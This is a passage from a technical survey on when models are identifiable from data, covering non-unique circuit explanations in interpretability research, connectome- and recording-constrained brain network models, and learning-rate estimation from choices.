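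The test used simulated sequences of 63 positions with two equally common modes. The proportion of the modes was the only unknown, and the model's estimate of it started at 0.4. When every mask left 31 positions visible, the theory predicted that halving the error would take about 1.1 billion training steps, and no run did so within 100,000. When a tenth of the masks left only one position visible, halving the error took 776 steps with exact gradients and a median of 900 with randomly sampled gradients.

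Common ways of choosing masks differ greatly in how often they leave at most one position visible. With 63 positions, drawing the masking rate uniformly between 0 and 1 does this about 3 per cent of the time. Masking each position with a fixed 50 per cent chance does it about 7 times in 10¹⁸, and masking exactly half of the positions never does.

With more than two modes, identifying their proportions depends on which modes the contexts leave uncertain, as well as on how much uncertainty remains. Suppose prose and two programming languages each make up a third of the data, and the contexts always distinguish prose from code but never one language from the other. A model that assigns proportions of a half to prose and a quarter to each language makes the same predictions as the true distribution under every mask, because the contexts leave uncertainty only between the two languages, whose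 relative proportions are correct in the model.

Only a full mask, which hides every position, guarantees recovery for every possible data distribution. If the data consist of two sequences that differ at every position, a single visible position identifies the sequence, so only a full mask gives information about their proportions. The guarantee also requires the loss to score the masked positions jointly. If the loss scores each position separately, a full mask gives only the frequency of each token at each position. An equal mix of the sequences 00 and 11 then looks the same as an equal mix of 01 and 10, and distinguishing them requires masks that leave one position visible.

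## Circuits inside a trained network

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that researchers say produces a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. The parts may be single units or, in a language model, attention heads and feed-forward blocks, together with the connections (edges) between them. Researchers usually look for circuits in networks whose weights they know exactly, so weight symmetries cause no ambiguity and no further channel can add information. It is still undetermined which parts produce the behaviour and what each part computes. Several explanations can pass the same test, because a test uses only some of what the weights determine.

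### Testing an explanation

To test a circuit, an experimenter ablates the rest of the network, replacing its activations with values that don't depend on the current input. Zero ablation sets them to zero, mean ablation sets them to their averages, and resampling copies them from a run on a different input. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network give different answers.

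Suppose two units each output 1 for French texts and 0 for others, and a network labels a text French if their sum exceeds 0.5. Either unit alone gives the same labels as the pair, so each is a circuit with zero error. Ablating one unit at a time would suggest that neither matters.

An interchange intervention tests a claim about what part of a network computes. The experimenter runs the network on one input, called the source, and records a unit's activation. She then runs it on another input, the base, and overwrites the unit with the recorded value. She makes the same swap in the algorithm that she thinks the network follows. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base–source pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer after the swap.

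One example is a network with two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1. Its hidden units compute p = A + B and r = 2 − A − B, and its output is the smaller of p and r. The output counts as yes if it is above 0.5.

| Inputs | p | r | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | no |
| Exactly one is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Both 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | no |

If an analyst counts a unit as on when its value is above 0.5, unit p detects "A or B", unit r detects "not both", and the answer is yes when both units are on. If the cut-off is 1.5 instead, p detects "A and B", r detects "neither", and the answer is yes when both units are off. Both explanations, the OR reading and the AND reading, fit every activation and every output.

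An interchange intervention separates the OR and AND readings. With base (0, 0) and source (1, 1), the experimenter overwrites p with 2 while r stays at 2, so the output is 2 and the answer is yes. Because both units are on, the OR reading predicts yes and the AND reading predicts no. Over all 16 pairs of base and source, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for p is 1 under the OR reading and 0.375 (6/16) under the AND reading.

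An IIA of 1 doesn't determine where a variable is located. If the network copied p into another unit and then used only the copy, swapping either one would have the same effect, and both locations would have an IIA of 1.

### Counting explanations in small networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's criteria single out one explanation. They trained networks small enough that they could enumerate the candidate explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three units, learned XOR, the function in the example above. In one test, they ran every possible circuit on its own and then looked for logic gates that matched its activations. In the other, they took two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of units that implemented the algorithms' steps with an IIA of 1.

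| Question | Criterion | Result for one XOR network |
|---|---|---|
| Which circuit produces the behaviour? | Zero circuit error | 85 circuits |
| What does a given circuit compute? | Gates consistent with its activations | 536 readings per circuit on average |
| Which algorithm does the network follow? | IIA of 1 | Both candidates pass |
| Where is the algorithm located? | IIA of 1 | 159 locations for the two algorithms together |

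As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. These medians exclude networks for which a search found no explanations. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one location for one algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit with one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

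The counts depend on which explanations are treated as different. Adding an idle unit to a circuit with zero error gives another circuit with zero error, so many of the 85 may contain one another. For a second XOR network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues report that four of 56 logical formulas for XOR had an IIA of 1. Two of them amount to "at least one input is on, and not both", written with different negations. The other two add a redundant second check that at least one input is on. The algorithm was therefore nearly settled, but each of these formulas still had two or four possible locations in the network.

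Activations alone constrained the interpretation much less, leaving 114,230 possible readings of the same network. In one of its circuits, a hidden unit detects "not both" if the cut-off is −0.003 and "neither" if it is 0.321, the same ambiguity as in p and r. The two searches differ in other ways, so their counts aren't directly comparable.

Enumerating every circuit is impossible in large networks. An exhaustive search of only the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones found 3,209 circuits with zero error. Each of these could complete any valid circuit in the earlier layers, so if the full network has a valid circuit, it has at least 3,209.

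### Different circuits in language models

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that identify indirect objects. The model reads a text such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to" and has to rank "Anna" above "Tom" as the next word. The search penalised edges that an earlier circuit had used. It found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that shared 96 edges, or 4.1 per cent of their union. Each circuit was right on every prompt with all other edges set to zero. Across 20 searches without the penalty, the circuits had 987 edges on average, but only 20 edges appeared in every circuit.

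The two units that detect French are independent copies, but the two circuits are not. When the researchers removed either circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to about 46 per cent, no better than guessing between the two names. The few shared edges may therefore matter more than their number suggests. Chen and colleagues found a chain of three edges that reaches 86.7 per cent accuracy by itself. Removing any one of the three from the full model leaves accuracy above 99 per cent, but removing any two lowers it to about 31 per cent. Separate searches on the task's two sentence patterns found accurate circuits that used none of these edges, so even this chain is not indispensable.

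Circuits with different edges may still do the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using either common or rare words as inputs. The circuits for rare words were larger and had different edges. But edges found with one group of words also helped with the others, and in all models except the smallest, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches with the same kind of words also gave different circuits. They conclude that the search returns one of a set of equivalent circuits. To check that their method could detect a real difference, they trained small models to use two separate mechanisms, and the method distinguished the two.

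That conclusion doesn't extend to every task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found on one variant of a task was faithful to another variant in fewer than half of the pairs tested. Two circuits can therefore differ because the search chose between equivalent options, or because the model handles the inputs differently. Running each circuit on the other's inputs helps tell these cases apart.

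### Every subset of twelve neurons

Goodfire, an interpretability company, reported that removing 18 neurons changed Qwen3-32B's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons such a change needs, using smaller models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The questions had two steps, such as who killed the father of the film's main character. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question, such as who the main character is. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer (Simba in this example) in 28 of 32 question-model pairs. Doing the same with 12 random neurons never did.

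Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons. Across the 28 cases, the smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons. In 17 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it.

Alternatives without shared neurons were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. Yavuz measured confidence by the margin, the difference between the logits of the correct and the intermediate answer. Such alternatives existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, compared with 4 of the 13 cases with a larger margin. This comparison is exploratory, because Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results and the cases with small margins came from different questions and models than the cases with larger margins.

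Simple arithmetic could produce the same pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 2.5, any three neurons change the answer, so the 12 can be split into four separate groups that each change it. If the margin is 6.5, changing the answer takes seven neurons, and any two groups of seven share at least two. The measured effects roughly added up, though subsets had somewhat less effect than the sum of their neurons' individual effects.

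Failing to find an alternative doesn't show that a group is unique, because the test covers only the 12 selected neurons. Yavuz also identified alternatives by their effect on the margin and did not check the text the model then wrote.

### How the intervention changes the result

Different ablations can support opposite conclusions about the same neurons. In another experiment, Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities with two possible answers each. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the margin by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons barely changed it. The effect carried over to new questions. But when Yavuz replaced the selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, the margin hardly changed.

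Each neuron had nearly the same activation on every question. If a unit always has the value 2.5 and later layers add it to the logit of the correct answer, zero ablation lowers that logit by 2.5, and resampling changes nothing. Zero ablation tests whether the model depends on the unit's usual value, while resampling tests whether it depends on how the value varies between inputs. Together they show the model depends on these neurons but gets no information from them about which capital is correct. Zero ablation alone could suggest that the neurons store facts about capitals, and resampling alone that they do nothing.

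The two ablation methods gave similar results in the two-step task. Yavuz used zero ablation to select a group of neurons in Qwen3-1.7B. Setting their activations to zero lowered the margin by 1.31 times its original size, and replacing them with values from another question lowered it by 1.37 times. Whether the choice of ablation matters thus depends on how much the activations vary between inputs.

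The choice of ablation method also affects automated searches. Chen and colleagues ran a standard search algorithm, ACDC, on GPT-2 with the same threshold and two kinds of ablation. Replacing activations with values from altered prompts gave circuits with 353 edges on average, and zero ablation gave circuits with 2,195.

Instability between runs can also have other causes. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, note that the effect of one specified intervention on one input is identifiable and can be computed exactly, but a circuit summarises such effects over many inputs. When they resampled the prompts and repeated the search, pairs of the resulting circuits shared on average 56 per cent of their combined edges. Part of this variation could come from too few prompts or approximate calculations, and improving either would reduce it.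 The difference between zero ablation and resampling ablation would remain, because the two measure different effects.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts would write the same technical documentation about a model, of the kind the EU AI Act might require. The study varied seven choices at once, including the search objective, the ablation, the score used to evaluate circuits and the wording of the prompts, with all options taken from published work. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, 7,561 of 15,840 combinations produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of their edges.

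Mahale turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. The statements from two analyses differed 73 per cent of the time. Differences in circuit size explain much of this disagreement. Among circuits of the same size, the layer part of the statement differed in 27 per cent of pairs, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits.

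These figures overstate how many valid explanations exist, because many of the circuits don't perform the task. A third of them had only ten edges, and the smallest circuits were right on about 51 per cent of prompts, about the rate for guessing. The largest were right on about 95 per cent. Mahale also argues that the circuits are not interchangeable, because they agreed on individual prompts barely more often than their accuracies would produce by chance. But two circuits that are each right 95 per cent of the time and make unrelated errors still agree on about 90 per cent of prompts, so for accurate circuits, low agreement beyond chance mostly means that their rare errors differ.

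### Stricter tests

Some alternatives disappear if a circuit has to reproduce more of the model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues ran another search method, edge pruning, with two objectives. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6 per cent of their edges when the circuits only had to choose the right name, and 34 per cent when they had to match the model's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. The circuits found with the second objective were larger and still not unique.

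Interventions rule out further explanations, as they ruled out the AND reading, but only if the analyst limits how a variable may be encoded. In a language model, a variable may be spread over many units, so researchers search for a map that extracts it from the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if this map can be any invertible function, every algorithm that solves a task has perfect IIA in every network that solves it, under fairly weak assumptions. In their experiments, flexible maps reached 100 per cent IIA on the indirect-object task even in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With linear maps, IIA came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. High IIA with a linear map is therefore evidence about the trained network only if the network encodes information linearly, which is also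 a common assumption behind steering vectors. Running the same test on an untrained copy shows how much of the score comes from the map.

In their study of small networks, Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out, or to pass several different tests. They doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would be enough, since a difference of one unit is a weak reason to reject an entirely different explanation. Some of the alternative explanations may result from describing the network in too much detail. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) argues that interpretability researchers work at the wrong level when they treat low-level components as the variables of an explanation. The OR reading, for instance, stays the same whether an analyst locates its first variable in p or in a copy of p. *Tracking Equivalent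 Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accepts that comparing explanations means giving up uniqueness, because each explanation depends on a chosen level of description.

Users may also not need a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that explanations could be judged by whether they predict and help control behaviour, and that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different quantities but predict the same results. The OR and AND readings, by contrast, predict different results when p is overwritten, although they agree on every ordinary input. An engineer who relied on the AND reading to predict the effect of overwriting p would be wrong in 10 of the 16 cases. When the weights are also unknown, as in brain models fitted to recordings, researchers can check such a prediction only by intervening on the brain itself.

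## Network models of the brain fitted to wiring and recordings

Neuroscientists often model a brain circuit as a recurrent neural network, in which units stand for neurons and can influence each other in loops. Training adjusts the connection weights until the units reproduce recorded activity. Researchers then study the fitted network instead of the brain, because they can measure and change every part of it. But current techniques record at most tens of thousands of neurons at once, a tiny fraction of most circuits in the cortex, and a network that reproduces the activity of those neurons may work differently from the circuit.

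The connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which, is a second observation channel. Researchers build it by imaging brain tissue with an electron microscope and counting the synapses, or contact points, between each pair of neurons. The connectome doesn't show how strongly a neuron responds to the input it receives.

### Two circuits with the same fitted model

In the simplest recurrent model, each neuron's activity decays with a time constant τ unless input keeps it up. A pattern of activity that feeds back into itself with strength λ, an eigenvalue of the weight matrix, decays with the longer time constant τ/(1 − λ). At λ = 0.99 the pattern lasts 100 times as long as the activity of a single neuron, and at λ = 1 it never decays.

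A circuit can use such a pattern to keep a running total of its input, for example while an animal weighs evidence. The input pushes the activity along a line of stable states, called a line attractor, and the activity stays wherever the input leaves it. A functionally feedforward chain can keep a running total without such feedback. Each group of neurons passes the signal to the next group and also to the last one, which adds up the delayed copies. All eigenvalues of the chain are zero, and its memory lasts only as long as a signal takes to travel through it.

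In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) simulated one circuit of each type and recorded 5 per cent of the neurons in each. They used a standard method to fit each recording, a linear recurrent model with five hidden variables. Both fits matched the recorded activity very well.

Researchers have tested fitted models for line attractors using the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between a model's two longest time constants. They take a score above 1, meaning a ratio above 2, as a sign of a line attractor. Both fits scored above 6, so in each model one pattern lasted more than 64 times as long as the next. The first circuit did have a line attractor, but the chain did not.

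A small model can't imitate a long chain. If five variables with fixed time constants pass a signal along, they can hold it for only about five time constants, so the fit has to use strong feedback to reproduce a longer memory. The good match to the data did not reveal this reliance on feedback. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* likewise cautions that accurately reconstructing neural activity can be an unreliable sign that a model has the right dynamics.

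### How a hidden neuron produces false slow dynamics

Qian and colleagues derive an exact formula for a simpler setting, in which independent noise of equal size drives every neuron and the recording is very long. Let B be the circuit's weight matrix, S the covariance matrix of all its neurons, and P the matrix that selects the recorded ones. Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, the fitted weight matrix is

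 = PBSPᵀ(PSPᵀ)⁻¹

If the experimenter records every neuron, P is the identity matrix and the fitted weight matrix equals B. Otherwise, the fitted matrix is the true weights among the recorded neurons plus the weights from hidden neurons onto recorded ones, multiplied by the matrix that best predicts hidden activity linearly from recorded activity. The fit therefore represents the influence of hidden neurons as extra connections among the recorded ones.

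Suppose that, in a chain of two neurons, a hidden neuron excites a recorded neuron with weight 2, neither excites itself, and both have the time constant τ. When the recorded neuron is active, the hidden neuron tends to be active too, which slows the fall of the recorded neuron's activity. A model without the hidden neuron can account for this slow fall only by making the recorded neuron excite itself. The best estimate of the hidden neuron's activity is one third of the recorded neuron's activity, so the fitted self-connection has strength 2 × 1/3 = 2/3, and the fitted time constant is τ/(1 − 2/3) = 3τ. With a weight of 10 instead of 2, the fitted time constant would be 51τ.

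This error comes from misspecification, since the model does not include a hidden neuron. The recording contains some evidence against the model. At a lag of 3τ, the correlation between the recorded neuron's earlier and later activity is 0.15, while the fitted model gives 0.37. Adding hidden variables would remove this mismatch, but the fits to the two integrators had hidden variables and still gave the chain a line attractor.

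If all connections are symmetric, meaning that the two neurons in each pair influence each other equally, the formula never gives a pattern slower than the slowest one in the circuit. For example, if two neurons excite each other with weight 0.5 and the experimenter records one of them, the slowest pattern in the circuit has a time constant of 2τ, and the fit gives 1.33τ. Qian and colleagues accordingly found no false attractors in symmetric networks. But real circuits have many one-way connections. In nonlinear networks without symmetry, they also found fits with false stable states and false limit cycles, in which activity repeats in a loop.

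Fitting a model to partial recordings can recover an attractor that exists. *CORNN* (2023) describes a fitting method tested on a simulated network that had an attractor similar to a limit cycle. Although the researchers had hidden some of the neurons and varied their time constants, the fitted model reproduced the observed neurons' response to a distracting input that was absent from training. But because fitting can also produce an attractor that doesn't exist in the original network, finding one in a fitted model is weak evidence that the brain has one.

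### Wiring without the properties of neurons

Two circuits with the same connectome can behave differently. Suppose a neuron excites itself through a synapse of known strength 1, but its gain (how strongly it responds to input) is unknown. Its activity decays with a time constant of 2τ if the gain is 0.5 and 10τ if the gain is 0.9. The wiring diagram is the same in both cases, but a recording of the decay would determine the gain.

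Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, study how many recordings are needed to resolve this ambiguity in a whole network. They simulate a "teacher" network that represents the brain and train a "student" network to match the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons. The student has the teacher's wiring but not its gains, its biases (which set how much input a neuron needs before it responds) or other single-neuron properties. The full paper, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, reports that networks with the same wiring often have different dynamics even when they perform the same task.

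The researchers recorded a small number of neurons and could infer the activity of the others with accuracy well above chance. The number they needed to record depended on the dimensionality of the network's dynamics (the number of independent patterns that combine to form its activity), not on the number of neurons in the network.

To see why, imagine a circuit of 1,000 neurons in which the input to each neuron is a mixture of two shared signals. Neuron 1 receives the first signal, neuron 2 the second, and neuron 3 twice the first plus the second. The wiring fixes these proportions, but the signals themselves depend on the unknown gains and biases of all 1,000 neurons. If an experimenter measures an input of 1 to neuron 1 and, at the same moment, an input of 3 to neuron 2, then the input to neuron 3 must be 5. The same two measurements determine the input to every other neuron, and would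 do so even in a circuit of a million neurons if it had only two shared signals.

The choice of neurons to record matters, because if the second recorded neuron received only a multiple of the first signal, it would add nothing about the second signal. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar use their theory to rank neurons by how much recording each one would improve predictions for the rest. Without the connectome, the proportions of the two signals in each neuron's input are unknown, so the inputs to neurons 1 and 2 would not constrain the input to neuron 3. In Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's simulations, inferring unrecorded activity without the connectome failed.

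Knowing a neuron's input is not enough to predict its output, which also depends on the neuron's gain and bias. This may be one reason the predictions were well above chance but not exact. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar tested the method on networks built from two real fly connectomes, a movement circuit in the larva and the circuit that tracks head direction in the adult. The activity still came from a simulated teacher, so these tests show what the method can recover if the model of each neuron is right.

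### Wiring and a task in the fly's visual system

If researchers know what a circuit computes, they can train a model with the circuit's wiring to do that computation, instead of fitting it to recordings, and then check whether the model's neurons respond like the real ones. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues did this for the parts of the fruit fly's visual system that detect motion in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024).

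Their network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Each weight is the number of synapses between two neurons multiplied by the strength of a single synapse, which depends only on the types of the sending and receiving neurons. Data on neurotransmitters and receptors determined whether each connection excites or inhibits. This left 734 free parameters, compared with well over a million in a network without the connectome. The researchers fitted these parameters by training the network to estimate motion in video clips, without using any recordings of neural activity.

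They trained 50 such networks from different starting points and compared the ten that performed the task best with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Some neurons respond more strongly when light increases (ON cells) and others when it decreases (OFF cells). The median prediction of the ten networks was right for all 32 cell types whose preference was known, and the best network was right for 30. The networks also had the correct motion detectors. T4 cells responded to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark edges, while their input cells had no preferred direction.

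The wiring and the task contributed different information. When Lappalainen and colleagues kept the wiring but gave the neurons and synapses random properties, the networks still predicted ON and OFF preferences accurately but predicted preferred directions poorly. Whether a cell responds to light or dark depends largely on the number of inhibitory steps between it and the photoreceptors, which is fixed by the wiring and the signs of the connections. Detecting motion requires comparing what happened at one point with what happened at a neighbouring point a moment earlier. The delays in that comparison depend on the neurons' time constants, which the connectome doesn't show. Trained networks that had only the connectivity between cell types, not the detailed wiring between neurons, also predicted activity poorly.

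The 50 networks had different parameter values, so the wiring and the task did not determine the parameters, though they constrained the responses of many cells much better. Where the networks' predictions agree about a cell type that nobody has recorded, Lappalainen and colleagues treat the agreement as a measure of confidence. They predict, for example, that a type called TmY3 responds to the motion of bright edges, although it receives no input from known motion detectors. But predictions that agree could all be wrong, since the networks share the same simplified neurons, the same training task and a connectome that the researchers assembled from separate reconstructions and assumed to repeat regularly across the eye.

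### Rewired copies of the fly network

If the connectome matters, networks with altered wiring should do worse. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, compared the fly network with rewired copies that had the same number of neurons, connections and free parameters. The task was to report the direction of a moving edge. Dhiman compared the networks' losses (their errors on the task) and average activity after 5 and 10 training steps.

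In the first comparison, the connectome did much better than a random network, but both networks started from parameters already trained on the connectome, which favoured it. Dhiman then started both networks from the same untrained parameters. A third comparison also kept each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections the same in both networks. The table shows how much higher the rewired network's loss and activity were than the connectome's after five steps.

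| Starting parameters | Rewired copy | Difference in loss | Difference in activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the connectome | Random connections | 0.184 | 1.206 |
| Untrained | Random connections | −0.002 | 0.032 |
| Untrained | Same number of connections per neuron | 0.0003 | −0.011 |

Dhiman concludes that the connectome's apparent advantage came from the unfair comparison and largely disappears under fair conditions. Five different rewired copies of the third kind gave the same result.

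The conclusion holds for the first steps of training, but the experiment gives little evidence about later ones. The losses in the fair comparison were about 0.515. If the software averages the error over the two coordinates of the direction, as standard software does, a network that always output zero would have a loss of 0.5, so probably none of the networks had yet learned the task. The rewired copies of the third kind were also fairly close to the original. Dhiman made 250,000 swaps, and each swap changes two connections, so at least two thirds of the 1.5 million connections stayed unchanged.

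The two studies also measure different things. Lappalainen and colleagues claim that the connectome helps to predict how particular neurons respond, but Dhiman did not compare any network with recorded responses. Many differently wired networks can learn the same task, so equal performance is not evidence that their neurons behave alike. A stronger test would be to train rewired networks fully and then compare their ON and OFF cells and preferred directions with the recordings.

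### A simulated zebrafish with known equations

Researchers cannot check whether a model fitted to a real animal has found the true equations, because nobody knows them. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, used a simulated larval zebrafish instead. The fish turns and swims to follow moving patterns. They recorded all 36 units of the circuit that connects its eyes to its swimming commands, trained models on three visual stimuli, and kept a fourth for testing.

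Recorded neural activity alone was not enough to identify the true model, and a researcher who judged models only by how well they predicted activity from past activity would have rejected it. Without the signals from the eyes, the circuit's true equations predicted future activity worse than a baseline that assumed no change, because activity in the circuit dies away when nothing drives it. With those signals, the error of the true equations fell to the limit of numerical precision.

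Lueckmann and colleagues then had a language model write and revise the code of candidate models, and kept the ones that predicted best. The best model's average error on familiar stimuli was almost a tenth that of standard forecasting methods, but its predictions were much worse on the new stimulus. It had replaced the real inputs to one group of neurons with connections among those neurons that the circuit lacks.

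In a second search, the language model also received wiring information, including which connections exist but not their strength or whether they excite or inhibit. The best model from this search predicted the responses to the new stimulus far more accurately. It also recovered which connections excite and which inhibit, and their relative strengths. Its error in the effective connections between units was less than a thirtieth of the unconstrained model's.

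A yes-or-no map can add this much because it rules out weights that the recording cannot. In the ReLU unit whose two inputs were always equal, the weights (1, 2) and (3, 0) gave the same activations. A map that shows no connection from the second input leaves only (3, 0). If both connections existed, the map would not determine the weights.

Lueckmann and colleagues recorded every unit without noise, so their test doesn't show how far a wiring map can make up for unrecorded neurons. Models of real brains are larger and must combine incomplete data. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* (Ito, Haufler and colleagues, 2026) fitted a model of about 67,000 neurons in the mouse's primary visual cortex to a connectome, measurements of synapses and single neurons, and recordings of activity. After training only on brief responses to drifting stripes, the model generalised to new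 contrasts and natural scenes. This is evidence that the model is useful for prediction, but other parameter values might generalise equally well, much as several circuits can explain one trained network.

### Stimulating the circuit

Stimulation can expose a false attractor directly. In the two-neuron chain, suppose the weight from the hidden neuron to the recorded one is 2. When the recorded neuron reaches an activity of 3 on its own, the hidden neuron's activity averages 1 and provides an input of 2, so the recorded activity initially falls at a rate of 3 − 2 = 1 per τ. The fitted model, with its time constant of 3τ, predicts the same rate. If the experimenter instead sets the recorded neuron to 3, the hidden neuron's activity averages 0, and the recorded activity initially falls at a rate of 3 per τ. After τ it has fallen to 1.1, whereas the fitted model predicts 2.1.

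Qian and colleagues likewise conclude that perturbing activity directly is the main way to check a suspected attractor. Models often fail this kind of check. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* reports how well recurrent networks fitted to recordings predict trials in which experimenters controlled neurons with light. The generic networks that most researchers use predicted these trials poorly. Some biological constraints, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons with structured connections, improved the predictions for both simulated data and recordings from mice.

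Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, prove what stimulation can add to recordings when a few hidden variables drive all the recorded neurons. Without stimulation, and under conditions that include normally distributed noise, the recordings determine these variables only up to an invertible linear map and a shift. For example, if the true variables are a and b, a model whose variables are a + b and a − b fits equally well.

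Stimulation that sets a to a chosen value distinguishes the two models. While the stimulation lasts, a no longer depends on its own past, but b still does. In the other model, a + b and a − b both contain b, so both still depend on the past. Tolle and colleagues prove that if, for every pair of variables, some stimulation affects exactly one of the two, only the order, scale and zero point of the variables remain ambiguous.

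Each variable must therefore be affected by a different combination of stimulation sites. Three sites give eight combinations, counting the one with no site, so they could in principle separate up to eight variables. The proof assumes that stimulation completely overrides the variable's own dynamics, which a weak current that only adds to ongoing activity does not do.

Tolle and colleagues simulated three proposed mechanisms of decision-making that can produce indistinguishable activity. In the first, activity decays to a single resting state; in the second, it accumulates along a line attractor; in the third, it falls into one of two stable states. A nonlinear model fitted to recordings with stimulation recovered all three mechanisms. A linear model recovered the first two but merged the two stable states of the third into one, so stimulation doesn't correct a model that cannot express the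 true dynamics. In recordings from macaques and people, they also predicted responses to stimulation that the model had not been fitted to, though no one knows the true mechanism in those cases.

### Stitching partial recordings together

An experimenter who can't record all neurons at once can record different groups in different sessions. *Recovering Sparse Neural Connectivity from Partial Measurements* (Simeon, 2026) combines these recordings through their covariances. In a linear network that updates in discrete time steps, the weight matrix equals the covariance between activity at consecutive steps, multiplied by the inverse of the covariance within a step. Each entry of the two covariance matrices involves only two neurons. If every pair appears together in at least one session, the experimenter can fill in both matrices and compute all the weights.

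For example, recording every pair among three neurons takes three sessions with two neurons each. Fitting each session separately would turn the influence of the missing neuron into false connections, as in the two-neuron chain. Combining the covariances from all three sessions before fitting avoids this, even though no session includes all three neurons. Pairs that are never recorded together leave a gap in the covariances, as separate measurements of two variables did in the differential-equation models.

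Covering every pair of neurons takes many sessions when each session records few neurons. A session that records 5 per cent of the neurons includes only about 0.25 per cent of the pairs, so covering them all takes at least 400 sessions. Simeon tested the method on simulated networks of 12 neurons. The typical error per weight was 0.094 when each session recorded all 12 neurons and 0.307 when each recorded a third of them, compared with 0.54 for guessing.

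Even complete recordings can fail to determine the weights without stimulation. Simeon's networks had internal rhythms that drove the neurons in only a few patterns, so the covariance matrix had no reliable inverse. With at least two thirds of the neurons recorded and no stimulation, the error was above 4, far worse than guessing. Moderate random stimulation of the neurons reduced the error to about 0.03. Stronger stimulation increased it again because the noise overwhelmed the activity that carried information about the weights. It would also have disrupted the natural activity the experimenter wants to study.

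Like any joint fit, stitching also requires the circuit to stay the same across sessions, but the animal may learn something or become drowsy between them.

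## Learning rates and decision thresholds from choices and response times

Psychologists usually study how people learn from rewards without a wiring diagram or recordings of the neurons involved. They have a person choose repeatedly between options, show the outcome of each choice, and fit a reinforcement-learning model to the sequence. They treat the fitted parameters, such as the learning rate, as traits and compare them between groups. Choices alone often constrain these parameters poorly, but most experiments also record response times, which are a second channel.

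### Learning rate and choice randomness

A standard model gives each option a value Q, the reward the person expects from it. After an outcome r, the value of the chosen option changes by α(r − Q), where α is the learning rate. The softmax function turns the values into choice probabilities. With two options, A and B, the log-odds of choosing A are β(Q_A − Q_B). The inverse temperature β measures how consistently the person follows the values, and at β = 0 the choices are random.

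Suppose both values start at 0 and a person wins 1 point every time she chooses A. After n wins, the log-odds of choosing A again are β(1 − (1 − α)ⁿ). After one win they equal αβ, a product, as in the two-weight network. A slow, consistent learner with α = 0.1 and β = 10 and a fast, erratic one with α = 0.2 and β = 5 would then both choose A with a probability of 73 per cent.

Later choices separate the two learners in principle, because the log-odds after two wins are 2 − α times the log-odds after one. But their probabilities after three wins are 94 and 92 per cent, and at no point do they differ by more than two percentage points. A difference of three standard errors at that point would take about 1,900 choices. The learning rate is therefore identifiable in theory and often not in practice. (Doubling all rewards and halving β changes no probability at all, an exact ambiguity that matters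 when the rewards themselves are unknown.)

*Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans* describes an experiment with fully predictable outcomes, in which the two parameters were so strongly anti-correlated that the researchers could not estimate both. They fixed the learning rate at 0.06 for everyone and repeated the analysis with six rates between 0.01 and 0.20. This works only if the learning rate is not the trait being studied.

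Ballard and McClure (2019), in *Joint modeling of reaction times and choice improves parameter identifiability*, calculated that the ambiguity increases the number of subjects a study needs. To detect a correlation of 0.3 between a learning rate and another variable with 80 per cent power, a researcher needs about 136 people, 60 per cent more than the 85 or so that the usual calculation suggests.

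### The drift-diffusion model

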